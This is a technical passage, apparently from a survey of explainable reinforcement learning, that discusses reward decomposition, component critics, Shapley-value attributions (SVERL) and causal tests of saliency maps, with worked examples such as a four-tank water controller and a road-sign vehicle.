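In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghost and energy-pill masks often looked alike. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the player can eat ghosts only after eating a pill, which they say violates their assumption of additive rewards. But the rewards are still additive. The difficulty is that they have related causes, which the orthogonality loss tries to separate.

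### How causal are the factors?

Lu and colleagues start from a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. The model divides the state into causal factors, which affect the agent's actions and rewards, and non-causal factors, which affect neither. This division is an assumption, and the learned masks pick out the causal factors only if training recovers it.

The training includes one intervention, on the scoreboard. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Lu and colleagues blend the amplitudes of the current screen with those of a random screen without a score, and keep the phases. They then train the network so that its features change as little as possible, by maximising

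$$\cos\bigl(\psi(s),\psi(\tilde s)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the altered image. This can teach the network to ignore the score, but the amplitudes describe the entire picture, so the change isn't confined to the scoreboard. The designer also has to know beforehand that the scoreboard is irrelevant.

The claim that the masks select causal factors has no comparable support. The sufficiency loss measures how well the factors predict the reward, and a good predictor need not be a cause. Suppose a small light on the screen came on whenever the gopher was within reach. A mask on the light could cover less of the screen than one on the farmer and the gopher, so the sparseness loss would favour it, even though switching off the light would not change the reward.

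Atrey and others tested saliency maps by changing objects in the game, and R-Mask's masks could be tested the same way. One could restore a saved state, move the gopher, repeat the action and see whether only the gopher reward changes. Passing this test would show only that a mask is right about how the game produces rewards. R-Mask's agent chooses actions using Q-functions that receive the full state, so one would also have to check whether moving the gopher changes the agent's component Q-values and its choice.

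## A four-tank controller: explaining an agent trained on one reward

Most agents learn from a single summed reward, and an operator whose controller works may not want to replace it with one that is easier to explain. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers written questions about a controller after training, and tests it on a system of four water tanks. The program can show which inputs moved the controller's output and which rewards will follow, but it doesn't connect the two.

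### Two pumps and four tanks

Each of two pumps sends part of its water to a lower tank and the rest to an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and tank 4 drains into tank 2. Pump 1 therefore fills tank 1 directly and tank 2 with a delay. Pump 2 does the reverse through tank 3. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), which uses the same simulated process, gives the equations. For the path from pump 1 to tank 2 they amount to

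$$A_4\dot h_4=(1-\rho_1)k_1v_1-a_4\sqrt{2gh_4},$$

$$A_2\dot h_2=\rho_2k_2v_2+a_4\sqrt{2gh_4}-a_2\sqrt{2gh_2}.$$

Here $h$ is a water level and $\dot h$ its rate of change, $A$ is the cross-section of a tank and $a$ that of its outlet, $g$ is gravity, $v$ is a pump's voltage and $k$ its strength, and $\rho$ is the share of a pump's water that goes straight to a lower tank.

The controller sets both voltages every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their setpoints, which are target levels that change every 40 steps. It has six inputs: the four levels and the two gaps between the lower levels and their setpoints. Its reward is

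$$r_t=-100\,e_{1,t}^2-100\,e_{2,t}^2-\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the gaps and $u$ the pair of voltages, all rescaled. The last term penalises abrupt changes of voltage. Because each pump affects both lower tanks, an action that helps one tank can harm the other.

Kim and colleagues trained the controller with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that suits continuous actions such as voltages. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the simulator, describes how SAC works. One network, the actor, gives a mean and a spread for each voltage, and the agent draws its action from the resulting distribution. Another network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates. A bonus for entropy, or randomness, keeps the agent exploring. After training, an operator can apply the mean voltages, and the controller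 no longer needs the critic.

### Attribution on one side, rewards on the other

The program applies DeepSHAP to the actor's output to show which inputs mattered. At 4,020 seconds, the gap in tank 2 contributed most to the voltage of pump 1 (+5.8), and the gap in tank 1 contributed most to the voltage of pump 2 (−1.35). Each pump responded most to the tank it doesn't feed directly, which makes sense if most of the pump's water goes through the upper tank.

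To show what the controller will achieve, the program splits the expected reward by component and by time. A language model receives the Python code of the reward function and rewrites it to return each part separately, with a name for each. The program then simulates the process forward from the current state and records the parts at every step. In slightly different notation, Kim and colleagues' equation for the result is

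$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}\bigl(\bar r_{c,0}+\gamma\,\bar r_{c,1}+\gamma^{2}\,\bar r_{c,2}+\dots\bigr),$$

where $\bar r_{c,t}$ is the expected amount of component $c$, $t$ steps after the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. At 4,000 seconds the penalty for tank 2 was by far the largest at first, and then the penalties for both tanks shrank. The controller accepted some penalty for changing the voltages in order to correct tank 2 quickly.

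This procedure needs no retraining, but the rewritten code needs checking because it will still run if the language model drops a factor of 100. The program uses a second language model to check generated code, but that model's instructions mention only alternative control policies, not rewards. An operator can run the old and new functions on the same recorded steps and compare the totals. The operator can also change one tank's level and check that only that tank's penalty changes, to catch swapped names.

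A simulation can also mislead when the future is uncertain. Kim and colleagues simulate the most probable future, following an earlier method, whereas the equation averages over all futures. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of a 100-point penalty, the most probable future contains no penalty, but the expected penalty is 10 points. For the tanks, one run is enough if the simulator has no random disturbances and the controller always applies its mean voltages. However, if the setpoint changes during the run, the simulation includes penalties that the controller couldn't have anticipated, because its inputs contain no information about when the next change will happen.

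### What the 96.7 per cent measures

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions, including 20 about important inputs and 20 about expected outcomes, and counted how often a language model chose the tool for the right type of explanation. They report an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. In their detailed results, GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 per cent with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6 per cent without them.

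This test measures routing, not faithfulness, which is whether an explanation correctly describes the controller. A program can choose DeepSHAP for the right question and still calculate the contributions wrongly. During the project, Kim and colleagues corrected an error in their SHAP code, which slightly changed the attributions and the written answer. They say the correction did not affect their main conclusions, and it could not have affected the routing score.

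The researchers judged the explanations themselves, using examples. The language model that writes the answers also receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the results to it, so it could write a plausible explanation even if the numbers were wrong. One could test the attributions by changing the gap in tank 2 and measuring how the actor's output responds. The predicted rewards could be compared with those the controller later collects.

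### Why the two explanations do not join

Neither calculation establishes that the controller raised pump 1 because of the gap in tank 2 in order to reduce the penalty for tank 2, although that may well be true. DeepSHAP divides a voltage among the inputs and the simulation divides a sum of future rewards among the components, but no equation connects the inputs' shares of the voltage to the components' shares of the reward.

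As in lunar lander, a component with a large value doesn't necessarily determine the action. When a setpoint jumps, the tank takes time to fill, so most of the early penalty may occur regardless of what the pumps do.

Nor can one divide the voltage itself among the rewards. Suppose a single pump with voltage $u$ affects two tanks, and in the current state the component Q-values are

$$Q_1(u)=-(u-4)^2,\qquad Q_2(u)=-3(u-8)^2.$$

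The first reward alone would be highest at 4 volts and the second at 8 volts. The sum of the two rewards is highest at 7 volts, a compromise that can't be split into a contribution from each reward. An attribution for the 7 volts could show that a certain input raised the voltage, but not whether it did so by changing the first reward's curve or the second's.

### Fitting a critic for each reward

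The missing step is to learn the component Q-values of the finished controller and attribute those. One keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed and trains a new critic for each reward component towards

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c\bigl(s',\pi(s')\bigr).$$

All the critics use the same next action, so their components describe a single policy, unlike those of HRA. One then applies an additive attribution method to each $Q_c(\cdot,a)$, using the same baseline for all components and holding the action $a$ fixed. This gives an attribution table like BEERL's, but for a controller whose network never had separate outputs for each reward. Kim and colleagues did not take this step.

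Training new critics for a finished controller has several drawbacks, starting with the data it requires. The controller takes nearly the same action whenever it is in the same state, so its records contain little about other actions. An operator therefore needs a simulator, stored experience from training or deliberate trials on the real plant. The data must also include everything the rewards depend on. In the four-tank process, the penalty for changing the voltages depends on the previous voltages, which are not among the controller's six inputs. The new critics can take these voltages as extra inputs without any change to the actor.

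Errors in the new critics are a more serious problem, because an attribution explains the critic it is applied to. A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, but here the actor chooses the action, and it was trained without the new critics. If the critics' sum is highest at 9 volts and the actor chooses 7, the table doesn't explain the choice. The sum should also differ from the value given by SAC's original critic, which includes the entropy bonus.

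MacGlashan and colleagues added component critics to SAC from the start of training, treating the entropy bonus as one more component. Their first version performed worse than ordinary SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor tends to exploit any overestimate. If one critic gives two components values of 5 and 3 and the other gives them 4 and 6, the lower total is 8, but taking the minimum of each component gives 4 + 3 = 7. They instead took all components from the critic with the lower total. They also adjusted the training steps so that improving one component's predictions did less damage to the others'. With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed SAC overall in eight environments. A critic fitted to a finished controller doesn't need this minimum, since the actor can no longer adapt to exploit its errors.

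### Which other action?

A cart can be pushed left or right, but a pump has any number of alternative voltages. In the single-pump example, the reason for choosing 7 volts depends on the comparison:

| Alternative | Advantage of 7 volts on reward 1 | Advantage of 7 volts on reward 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 volts | −9 | +45 | +36 |
| 8 volts | +7 | −3 | +4 |

The second reward explains why the agent chose this voltage rather than 4 volts, and the first explains why it did not choose 8 volts. Both explanations are correct, so the operator has to specify which alternative to compare the choice with, such as leaving the voltage unchanged.

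Kim and colleagues let users propose alternatives in words. One question was why the controller didn't hold the pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds. When this alternative was simulated, tank 1 overshot its setpoint, tank 2 fell short and the reward was much lower. The simulation changed ten consecutive actions. A difference between Q-values measures the effect of changing only the first action and then following the controller's policy, so the component critics would not reproduce this comparison.

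MacGlashan and colleagues avoid choosing an alternative by measuring how strongly each reward pulls on the current action. They compare the slope of the total Q-value with its slope when component $c$ is left out. Since only that component differs, their measure reduces to

$$I_c=\lambda\,\lVert w_c\nabla_aQ_c(s,a)\rVert,$$

where $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action and $\lambda$ a step size. A reward with a large value but a flat slope has little influence. In a test with a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points: when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and when it could no longer advance. At those points the penalty for falling took over.

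At 7 volts the slopes of the two example rewards are −6 and +6, so each has half the influence. The weighted slopes cancel at the best action, unless that action is at the limit of its range, so the measure can't rank two rewards against each other. It is more useful for the four-tank controller, which has three rewards. One could also attribute each slope to the inputs, to find which reading makes the reward for tank 2 favour a higher voltage for pump 1. But a slope describes only small changes in voltage, and a critic can predict values well and still have inaccurate slopes.

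### Predicting rewards for network controllers

CrystalBox, a method by Patel and colleagues, already learns component values for trained controllers, but it doesn't attribute those values to inputs. They tested it on two controllers for computer networks. One chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of a streamed video, and its reward components are quality, changes in quality and stalling. The other sets the rate at which a sender transmits data, a continuous action, and its reward components are throughput, delay and lost data.

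The future of such a system depends on network conditions that nobody can model well. Patel and colleagues therefore replay recorded conditions in a simulator, run the controller to the end of each recording and add up the discounted rewards of each type. A neural network then learns to predict these sums from the state and the first action. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so the neural network also learns about actions the controller would reject. The method needs a simulator, recordings and a reward that splits into parts. It works best when rewards arrive at every step, because totals that depend on rare events vary too much from run to run.

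On unseen recordings, CrystalBox predicted all three reward components more accurately than two methods that sampled possible futures, for both chosen and rejected actions. Each explanation took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampling methods. When Patel and colleagues trained the predictor together with the controller, either the predictions or the controller got worse. They suggest that the component values are harder to learn while the policy keeps changing, which supports fitting critics after training the controller.

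The recordings also limit what the network can learn. Patel and colleagues note in the extended version that most of the video connections were much faster than the highest quality required, and only a few were poor. The data therefore contain few of the conditions that cause stalls, which matter most to an operator. CrystalBox still detected most long stalls, while the sampling methods missed them all. It was also more accurate than those methods over the full set of video recordings, but by a smaller margin.

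Patel and colleagues also show why an operator might want both kinds of explanation. Their video controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in a similar one. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one decision, listed much the same inputs in both states and for both actions: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video and the amount of video in reserve. CrystalBox showed that choosing medium quality avoided stalling in the first state, and that stalling was not a concern in the second.

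They suspect that other methods based on inputs would fail in the same way. But LIME explained the choice of action, whereas attributing the predicted stalling penalty to the inputs could show which transmission times made a stall likely in one state and not in the other. However, CrystalBox's predictor receives the controller's internal representation of the state instead of the state itself. One can trace attributions back through that representation, but an input that the controller ignores would get no credit, even if it helps to forecast stalls.

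Patel and colleagues compared lowering the video quality with keeping it steady, and identified the reward component with the largest absolute difference, to guide the choice of reward weights. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the stalling component usually had the largest difference. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such states, and stalling was less often the main reason. But ignoring the sign of the difference can mislead. If the differences are +3, +3 and −5, the action is better overall, but the component with the largest absolute difference counts against it. An RDX that keeps the signs would avoid this mistake.

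### When each reward is expected

A component Q-value doesn't show whether a penalty is imminent or far off. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* writes it as a sum over time,

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^hO_{h,c}^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $O_{h,c}^{\pi}$ is the expected amount of component $c$ after $h$ steps. Unlike the simulated future of the tanks, each term averages over all possible futures.

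The method learns these terms without a simulator by predicting totals over longer and longer periods. Let $G_h$ be the expected discounted total over the first $h$ steps. Its training target is

$$o+\gamma\,G_{h-1}(s',a'),$$

where $o$ is the amount just observed and $a'$ is the policy's next action. Subtracting $G_h$ from $G_{h+1}$ leaves the discounted amount at step $h$. Each total depends only on the one for the next shorter period, so the estimates converge one after another, starting with a single step. The proof covers values stored in a table and requires every action to be tried repeatedly in every state.

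The explanation has to stop at some horizon $H$. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the part it leaves out is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With a horizon of 30 steps, this bound is 4 per cent of the largest possible value when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, as in the four-tank controller, and 74 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic at each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to collect its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after 9 or 10. With 9 units it usually refuelled first and didn't collect the passenger until about step 18. The forecast for 10 units also showed a possible penalty for running out of fuel at step 10. A designer who considers that risk too high could increase the penalty.

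The predictions were accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.001 for all six types of event, but the worst errors were much larger. For actions the policy chose, the largest error in an event's predicted probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 across the event types. For rejected actions, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.78, so a comparison between two actions could occasionally be badly wrong. The predictor for each event also took 5 million training steps, ten times as many as the policy. The researchers left continuous problems to future work.

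This method doesn't link the forecast to the inputs. Towers and colleagues make that link, but only for the total reward. They took trained Atari agents, retrained them to predict each of the next 40 rewards, and made a saliency map for each prediction. In Breakout, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead put more emphasis on the bricks. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals but may make different decisions, so the maps explain the retrained agents and may not explain the originals. Towers and colleagues suggest adding reward components as a next step.

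One could attribute every $O_{h,c}^{\pi}$ to the inputs with an additive method and still recover the ordinary table by summing the discounted steps. For the four-tank controller, six inputs, three rewards and 30 steps would give 540 numbers for a single action. Summing the steps within an early and a late period would reduce these to 36. That would be enough to examine what happened at about 4,000 seconds, when tank 1 at first moved away from its new setpoint. An input could increase the penalty for tank 1 in the early period and reduce it in the late one, and a single total would not show either effect.

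## Shapley values for reinforcement learning: what an attribution measures

Feature attributions for an agent can divide different quantities among the inputs. BEERL divides a component Q-value, whereas the program for the four-tank controller divides a pump's voltage. A reader who confuses the two can be misled even when both calculations are correct. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to agents without working out what the results meant. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues expanded this analysis into a framework they call SVERL ("Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning"), which has three separate targets.

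### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The three targets are the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. For each one, SVERL defines the quantity $v(S)$ that results when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley formula then divides the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none. Let $\tilde s$ be a random state from those the agent meets under its policy $\pi$, and let $\tilde s_S=s_S$ mean that it matches the current state $s$ on the features in $S$. The definitions are

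$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\;\big|\;\tilde s_S=s_S\bigr],$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\Bigl[\sum_{k}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Bigr],$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(\tilde s)\;\big|\;\tilde s_S=s_S\bigr].$$

The first formula is the average probability of action $a$ over all states with the same values for the known features. The second is the reward the agent collects if it acts on only those features whenever it is in state $s$. The policy $\mu_S$ uses the first formula's probabilities in $s$ and follows $\pi$ everywhere else. The third is the average of a value estimate $\hat V$, with the agent's behaviour unchanged.

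Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The vehicle loses 1 point per action and gains 10 on arrival, without discounting. At the first junction, turning left would be an equally short route to the destination.

| Target at the first junction | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's share | Distance's share |
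|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of turning right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (reward collected) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both features get credit for the vehicle's behaviour because the sign makes it turn right, but they get none for the outcome because either turn earns 8 points. Their shares of the prediction are negative because the sign shows that the vehicle is at the first junction, where the value is 8, rather than the second, where it is 9.

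Even the most useful input can have a negative share of a prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guessed AA and learned that one letter was in the right place. This clue had a large positive share of both the next action and its outcome. But its share of the prediction was strongly negative, because it left two possible codes and a clue of zero would have left only one.

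### What this means for reward components

An attribution table for component Q-values shows how each input changes a prediction of future reward for an agent that still sees every input. This is useful for finding out why a network predicts a penalty, but it doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did or how much reward an input helped it obtain.

The 2023 paper gives an example with Q-values on a small grid where moving north is best everywhere. The Q-value of moving north is 8 in the two lower cells and 9 in the two upper ones. In the lower cells, the agent's vertical position has a share of −0.5, although the agent would go north and earn the same reward without knowing its position.

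Comparing two actions, as an RDX does, only partly solves this problem. If a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is, north is better than a sideways move by 1 point in every cell, so the vertical position does not affect that comparison. But north is better than south by 1 point in the lower cells and 2 in the upper ones, and the share of −0.5 reappears. Such a comparison explains how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, which can vary without changing the action it chooses.

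The opposite error is more worrying for safety. Beechey and colleagues describe a noughts-and-crosses agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value estimate is zero in every state and no square has any share of it. Yet in one position where the agent must block a line or lose, the opponent's two marks have the largest shares of the outcome. The same problem affects the crash component of a competent lunar lander. Its value is close to zero in almost every state, so the entries in its row of an attribution table will be mostly near zero, even if the lander relies on its angle reading to avoid crashing.

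An outcome attribution for each reward component would address this. Beechey and colleagues treat the return, the discounted sum of future rewards, as a single quantity, so what follows is a derivation from their definitions and not a result of theirs. For component $c$, let

$$v_c(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\Bigl[\sum_k\gamma^k r_{c,t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Bigr].$$

Every component uses the same partially informed policy $\mu_S$, which comes from the agent's actual policy for the total reward. The weighted sum of the $v_c(S)$ is therefore $v_{\text{outcome}}(S)$. Because Shapley values are linear, the component attributions add up to the outcome attribution for the total reward.

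At the vehicle's second junction, a wrong turn takes it off the map and ends the trip. Without the sign it would turn the wrong way half the time. Splitting the reward into travel cost and arrival gives these shares:

| Reward component | Outcome: direction | Outcome: distance | Prediction: direction | Prediction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel cost | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Arrival | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
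| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both tables have the same totals as Beechey and colleagues, but they assign the sign's contribution to different reward components. In the prediction table, the sign contributes only to travel cost, because the vehicle reaches its destination from both junctions and the estimate for arrival is always 10. In the outcome table, the sign contributes only to arrival, because a vehicle that couldn't read it would incur the same travel cost on its next move but would often miss the destination.

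An outcome table applies to a state rather than an action, because a Q-value fixes the first action, and hiding inputs in that state can then affect the return only if the agent comes back to it. A lander almost never returns to exactly the same state and can soon correct one badly informed action, so its outcome shares would also be small. For such tasks, the global version in the 2023 paper is more useful because it removes features in every state. Recording each reward component during those runs would show whether a lander without its angle reading crashes more often or only burns more fuel.

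### Removing a feature

Beechey and colleagues compare two versions of the vehicle to show how much the treatment of missing features matters. Both act identically when the whole sign is visible. The first version ignores the distance and guesses if the direction is missing, while the second can work out the turn from either the direction or the distance. At the first junction, the first version gives direction a share of 0.5 and distance a share of 0, while the second gives each 0.25.

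SVERL takes the conditional approach, averaging over states that match the known features. It treats the vehicle like the second version because on this route a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right-pointing arrow. Beechey and colleagues prove that when some features are missing, this average is the best approximation, by mean squared error, to the original policy or value estimate.

The marginal approach, which SHAP commonly uses, ignores this link and creates two signs that don't exist: right with 2 miles, and left with 10 miles. Suppose a value network correctly outputs 8 and 9 for the two real signs, and outputs $u$ and $w$ for these two impossible ones. At the first junction, the marginal shares work out as

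$$\phi_{\text{direction}}=-0.25+\frac{u-w}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=-0.25-\frac{u-w}{4}.$$

| Network | $u$ (right, 2 miles) | $w$ (left, 10 miles) | Direction's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only distance | 9 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Uses only direction | 8 | 9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Extrapolates wildly | 29 | 9 | +4.75 | −5.25 |

All three networks give the correct output for every sign the vehicle will ever encounter. In the last row, an arbitrary output for an impossible sign produces two large shares that nearly cancel. They still sum to −0.5, so adding up the shares would not reveal the problem.

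Marginal values can still be useful. In the first two rows, they show which input the network uses, while conditional values are −0.25 for each feature in all three cases. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so exact zeros are rare outside contrived examples. The choice should depend on the purpose. An engineer looking for a faulty connection inside a component network needs marginal values, and should check how many of the filled-in states could occur. Conditional values are better for finding out what information an input carries about a reward.

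The attributions also depend on which states are used for averaging. If three quarters of the recorded states came from the first junction instead of half, the base value of the prediction would fall from 8.5 to 8.25, and each feature's share of the prediction at that junction would shrink from −0.25 to −0.125. For outcomes, the choice of states also determines how badly an uninformed agent performs. At the second junction, an uninformed vehicle would now turn the wrong way three times out of four, so its expected return would be 1.5 instead of 4, and each feature's share of the outcome would rise from 2.5 to 3.75.

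Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional shares of behaviour or predictions average exactly zero over the distribution of states that supplies the baseline. The vehicle's shares, for example, are −0.25 at one junction and +0.25 at the other. A global explanation that averages signed shares over those same states would therefore show zero for every reward component. An analyst has to summarise a narrower group of states or take absolute values, which are no longer additive. Outcome shares need not average zero.

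### The cost of exact values

An exact SVERL explanation requires averaging over the states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) tests a faster method on several versions of Mastermind. The smallest has 8 features and 53 states, or about 13,600 combinations of subset and state. The largest has 36 features and at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states, or about $2\times10^{22}$ combinations.

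The FastSVERL method trains one network on inputs with randomly hidden features. Since this network can't recover the hidden values, it learns the average action probability or value estimate given the visible ones. A second network learns to output the Shapley values for any state. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return when the agent can't see certain features in a given state.

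In the smallest game, the mean squared error for each part of an outcome explanation fell below 0.01, so the typical error was below 0.1. Errors in one network carried over to the next. In a variant for explaining behaviour, Beechey and Şimşek replaced the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state per training step. This halved total training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages.

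The networks also converged in games with 24, 30 and 36 features, after roughly the same number of updates in each. This is evidence that training remains manageable, but not that the explanations are right, because nobody can compute the exact values to compare them with. Beechey and Şimşek make the same distinction. They leave user studies and continuous states, such as those of cart-pole and the water tanks, to later work.

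FastSVERL makes its shares add up to the required total by dividing any remaining gap equally among the features. This can give a small share to an input that has no effect. In a component table, training a separate model for each component and another for the total would make every row add up, but not every column. Calculating the total's shares from the component shares avoids this mismatch.

### Attributions and causes

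Even an exact Shapley value is not evidence that something in the agent's world caused its decision. Researchers have often treated saliency maps as such evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

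Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of a game so that the altered screen was still one the game could produce. Besides the Breakout tunnel test, they used Amidar, in which a player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they couldn't show how it mattered.

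The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the link between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and inconsistent. Two of the five enemies showed statistically significant correlations, with opposite signs. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, they found no significant effect for any of them. These experiments tested saliency maps, not Shapley values, on one type of agent in two games. But readers of an attribution table can just as easily make the inference that failed here, from a highlighted object to a purpose.

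A feature can also influence an agent's actions without influencing its reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of finding the important parts of an image. Both learn a mask that hides as much of the image as possible, but one must keep the agent's action the same and the other only its reward.

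In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the action-matching mask kept the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. The reward-matching mask usually kept only the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the road in turn. The agent's return was about the same without the yellow line, slightly lower without the left line and much lower without the right one.

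Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line redundant and even fake. "Redundant" is fair with respect to the return, but "fake" goes too far, because their own measurements show that the line helped to reproduce the agent's exact actions. They also found that action matching still highlighted the line for an agent trained without it, but this does not prove that the attention is fake, because a network can respond to an object it never saw in training. They concede that action matching helps users to predict what the agent will do. In SVERL's terms, the action-matching mask concerns behaviour and the other mask concerns outcomes. The difference was much less visible in Atari games, where agents that saw only the masked images scored about equally well with either method.

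Matching the total reward can also miss changes in its components that cancel out. Duckietown's reward combines speed, lane position and a penalty for obstacles. If hiding a line made the agent faster but less well centred, the total might stay the same and the mask would omit the line. Matching each component separately would detect these changes.

### Testing a single cell

Beechey and colleagues agree that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, but they argue that attributions suggest hypotheses, which must then be validated. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative shares of the outcome. This suggested that seeing those squares unopened made the agent more likely to open them, and the shares for behaviour supported the idea. However, this check uses one attribution to support another, whereas Atrey and colleagues want an experiment. They recommend writing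 each claim in a falsifiable form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour.

One can put a cell of an attribution table into the same form. Suppose a cart-pole table shows that the pole's angular velocity lowers the cart-position value of pushing right by 3 points. The hypothesis might be that the agent expects to chase a falling pole away from the centre. Cart-pole is suited to testing this because a simulator can change one variable and hold the others fixed. The vehicle's road signs would not allow such a test, because direction and distance always change together.

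The first step is to recalculate the cell. With only four inputs, one can compute the exact Shapley value and rule out an error by a fast estimator such as DeepSHAP. Next, one picks a replacement for the angular velocity from recorded states in which the other three inputs are similar, and runs four tests:

| Test | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Angular velocity in the value network's input | Change in the cart position value of pushing right |
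| Choice | The same input, for both actions and both rewards | Whether the preferred action changes |
| World | The pole's actual angular velocity in the simulator | Change in the cart position reward collected after pushing right |
| Information | The agent's reading, but not the pole itself | Change in the cart position reward collected when the agent chooses freely |

The changes need not equal 3 points, because a Shapley value averages over many subsets of the inputs, whereas each test changes one input while the others stay known. The important comparison is between the first and third tests, which should agree if the component Q-value is accurate. If the estimate changes by 4 points but the collected reward changes by 0.2, the network has learned a false connection, and adjusting the reward weights would not fix it.

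If the two agree but the preferred action stays the same, the angular velocity helps predict the cart position reward but does not determine this action. The fourth test shows whether the agent needs the reading to earn that reward. It should be run twice, with the false reading given for a single step and then throughout the episode, because the agent may recover from one mistake.

One should choose the states and replacement values before looking at the results, and repeat the tests on a cell whose value is close to zero. If changing that cell's input shifts the cart position reward as much as in the original tests, the table does not separate the inputs that matter for that reward from those that don't.
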